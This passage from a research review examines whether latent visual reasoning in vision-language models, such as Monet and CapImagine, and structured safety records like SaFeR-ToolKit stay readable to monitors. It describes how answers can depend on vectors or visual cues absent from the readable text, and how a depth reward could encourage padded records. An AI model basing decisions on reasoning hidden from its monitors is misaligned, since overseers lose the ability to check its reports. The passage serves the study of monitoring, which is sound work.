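On four tests that mostly require finding small details in large images, Monet scored 3 to 10 points higher than Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It scored 1 to 5 points higher than a version of that model trained with ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples and standard reinforcement learning. So on three of the four tests, most of Monet's gain didn't require latent steps.

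### Whether the latent steps affect the answer

A monitor loses little if the steps it can't read don't affect the answer. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (Li, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether they do in Monet. While the model was running, the researchers replaced every latent vector with the same fixed vector, whatever the question. Accuracy went from 82.7% to 83.3% on V*, a test of finding small details, from 71.1% to 70.1% on HR-Bench-4K and from 46.9% to 46.2% on MME-RealWorld-Lite.

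Mirage, another latent-reasoning model, scored 77.0% on a route-planning task with its own vectors and 76.2% when random noise replaced them. Only vectors close to zero lowered the score substantially, to 35.5%, because the model began to repeat itself.

The latent vectors also depended very little on the input. Across 100 questions from five benchmarks, vectors at the same position were nearly alike, and the similarity increased at later positions in the latent block. Li and colleagues then wrote 30 new questions about the image regions that Monet's latent vectors should have described. The model answered 76.7% correctly when it had the image, but with only the vectors it did worse than when it guessed from the wording of the question.

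This conflicts with the evidence in *Monet*, where scores on the main tests were lowest when the model used no latent vectors. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) also removed the latent steps entirely. Monet scored 83% with or without them on questions like those in its training data, and its score on BLINK, a test of visual perception, fell only from 63% to 60%. These results are evidence against one possible explanation for the conflict, that the extra steps help even though their content doesn't.

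#### A text version of the same training

Li and colleagues also trained a model called CapImagine to put the same intermediate steps into words. They took Monet's training examples and had a model describe what each helper image added, such as a value in a highlighted part of a chart. After removing faulty examples, they had about 17,000 left. The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of models that all started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

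| Model | V* | HR-Bench-4K | HR-Bench-8K | MME-RealWorld-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.4 | 68.0 | 63.8 | 45.8 |
| Monet | 83.3 | 71.0 | 68.0 | 46.9 |
| Monet, trained on the 17,000 examples | 79.6 | 70.7 | 67.9 | – |
| CapImagine | 85.9 | 74.1 | 70.7 | 54.8 |
| CapImagine without the descriptions | 82.7 | 74.1 | 69.8 | 53.5 |

CapImagine beats Monet on all four tests, but the descriptions account for only part of the lead. For the last row, Li and colleagues replaced each description in the training data with a single marker, and the scores fell by 0 to 3.2 points. The rest of the lead must come from other differences in training, including the cleaner data. The largest gap, on MME-RealWorld-Lite, may not be real. Li and colleagues measured Monet at 46.9%, but Wang and colleagues reported 55.5%, which would put Monet slightly ahead.

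CapImagine's answers depend on reasoning text that a person or monitor can read. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite that text so that it led to a wrong conclusion, accuracy on V* fell from 85.9% to 22.5%. This isn't a fair comparison with the test on Monet, because misleading text does more harm than a meaningless vector.

Li and colleagues say that current versions of latent reasoning don't yet work as intended, but they don't reject the approach in general. Even if the latent vectors do nothing, the text around them may be incomplete, because the model still has the image vectors and may base its answer on information in them that the text leaves out.

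#### Why models ignore the latent steps

Viveiros and colleagues found the same thing in four models, including Monet. For each model and test, they could replace the latent vectors with at least one kind of uninformative content without changing accuracy by more than 2 points. Even vectors made from the correct helper images didn't consistently help.

They attribute this to the training data, in which most helper images are crops of the original photograph, so the latent vectors repeat information the model already has. To test this, they trained one model, LanteRn, on photographs with the relevant region masked, so that only the latent vectors contained information about that region. It scored 75% with vectors from the correct crop and about 60% with uninformative ones.

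In a second experiment, the model had to work out how one Tetris-like shape had turned and apply the same rotation to another. The helper image showed the rotation. The model was right 86% of the time when given latent vectors made from this image, and at or near the 25% expected from guessing when given uninformative ones. With vectors it generated itself, it was right only 33% of the time, so it had learned to use good vectors but not to produce them.

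Monitors can safely ignore the latent steps for now because they contribute so little. If developers fix both problems, the answer will depend on information in the vectors that appears nowhere in the text, and a monitor that reads only the text will miss it.

### Latent steps in larger models

*Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning*, from September 2026, is a step in that direction. Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning*, began with an earlier method called LVR and edited images so that the right answer usually changed. It changed in 81% to 86% of the pairs, but LVR changed its answer in only 6% to 13%. They then added a training signal that compares each latent vector $z_t$ with the image:

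$$g_t = \mathrm{sim}(z_t, p^+) - \max_{p^-} \mathrm{sim}(z_t, p^-)$$

Here $p^+$ is the average vector of the relevant image region, each $p^-$ is a similar average from an unrelated example, and $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Training raises $g_t$, with extra weight on the latent positions that receive more attention from the right answer than from wrong ones.

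In a 7-billion-parameter model, the latent vectors then responded far more to the edits. Replacing the eight vectors that the answer attended to most lowered the probability of the correct answer from 0.70 to 0.59. This 11-point drop is larger than the 4-point drop with LVR, but the correct answer was still more likely than not without the original vectors.

Xiao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-235B in this way, which they believe is the first use of latent visual reasoning at that size. Its scores rose from 80.0% to 81.9% on MMVP, from 73.5% to 75.4% on BLINK and from 69.8% to 71.0% on MME-RealWorld. The experiment shows that developers can train a very large model with this method, but it is weak evidence that the latent steps help at that size. The gains are small, and the comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same examples without latent steps.

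The simplest method of reading the latent vectors, which is to apply the model's output layer and see which word each vector is closest to, does not make them readable. Xiao and colleagues tried this on 376 vectors from 47 questions in their Gemma-3-12B model, and every vector came out as the same punctuation mark, the first character of the marker that closes the latent block. A simple predictor could still identify from the vectors which type of BLINK task the model was doing 99.9% of the time. That shows only that the vectors reflect the type of question, which the wording alone may reveal, whereas a monitor would need to know what the model had concluded about the image.

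### Training a model to translate its own latent steps

Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, tried in August 2026 to make latent steps readable by training one model both to reason in vectors and to translate them into text. The version for images uses three latent steps, which stand for a summary of the problem, a caption and the reasoning. Training combines two losses. The answer loss teaches the model to answer from the image, the question and the latent vectors $z$. The translation loss is

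$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{|s|}\log p(s \mid z, \text{instruction})$$

where $s$ is a reference text for a reasoning step, $|s|$ is its length in tokens and $z$ here is the matching latent vector. During translation the model has neither the image nor the question, so details specific to this image have to come from the vector. In that respect the translation resembles the second half of a cascade. If it mentions a towel beside the flame, the vector probably contained some information about the towel.

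A good translation doesn't prove that the answer relied on the vector. The model still has the image and the question when it answers, so its answer could be independent of its latent steps, as Monet's is, even if those steps translate well. The translation loss also rewards agreement with a reference text that someone else wrote, regardless of how the model reached its answer. One could check this by changing the vector until the translation no longer mentions the towel, then seeing whether the advice changes too.

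### Structured safety records

Another approach keeps the reasoning in text but gives it a fixed form. In *SaFeR-ToolKit*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL models to write a record with labelled entries before answering. The model describes the image in perception entries, assesses the user's intention and the risk in reasoning entries, and settles whether and how to help in decision entries. For the kitchen, the model might record that a cloth hangs next to a lit burner, that it could catch fire, and that the answer should warn the user.

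Xu and colleagues call the entries "virtual tools", but no outside program runs. The model writes every entry itself. To produce the training examples, a planner chose which kinds of entry to use and the order in which they could follow one another. Training then had three stages:

1. The model learned the format from 6,000 worked examples.
2. It learned to prefer good records to damaged ones, using 18,654 pairs. Some of the damaged records lacked a necessary entry, and others contradicted themselves.
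3. It practised on 6,000 further inputs through reinforcement learning.

The reward in the last stage is

$$R = 0.1\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{depth}} + 0.7\,R_{\text{quality}}$$

$R_{\text{depth}}$ is zero for records with fewer than three entries and reaches its maximum at six, if none repeats. For $R_{\text{quality}}$, Qwen3-VL-32B scores how safe and helpful the response is, whether it does the task, and how accurate and coherent the record is. An unsafe response can get only a small part of this reward. Because this judge accepts images, it can in principle detect a false perception entry, which the text-only judges in SafeCap could not.

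For the 7-billion-parameter model, the safety score rose from 53.2 to 86.3. Helpfulness also rose, from 52.9 to 80.8, so the model didn't become safer by refusing everything. The score for reasoning rigour rose from 19.3 to 85.3, and general ability hardly changed.

Xu and colleagues call the result "verifiable by design", which is true of the record's form. A program can confirm that the entries are present and in a permitted order, and a person can check the perception entries against the photograph far more quickly than they could check a long essay. Neither check shows that the answer followed from the entries. The model has the image throughout, so a visual cue can affect the decision without appearing in the record, as the thicker boxes did in Balasubramanian and colleagues' tests. The reward for depth could also encourage entries that lengthen the record without contributing to the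 decision.

A developer could close this gap by passing the perception entries and the question to a separate text-only model that makes the decision. The system would then be a cascade, and the entries would be a complete record of the visual information behind the decision.
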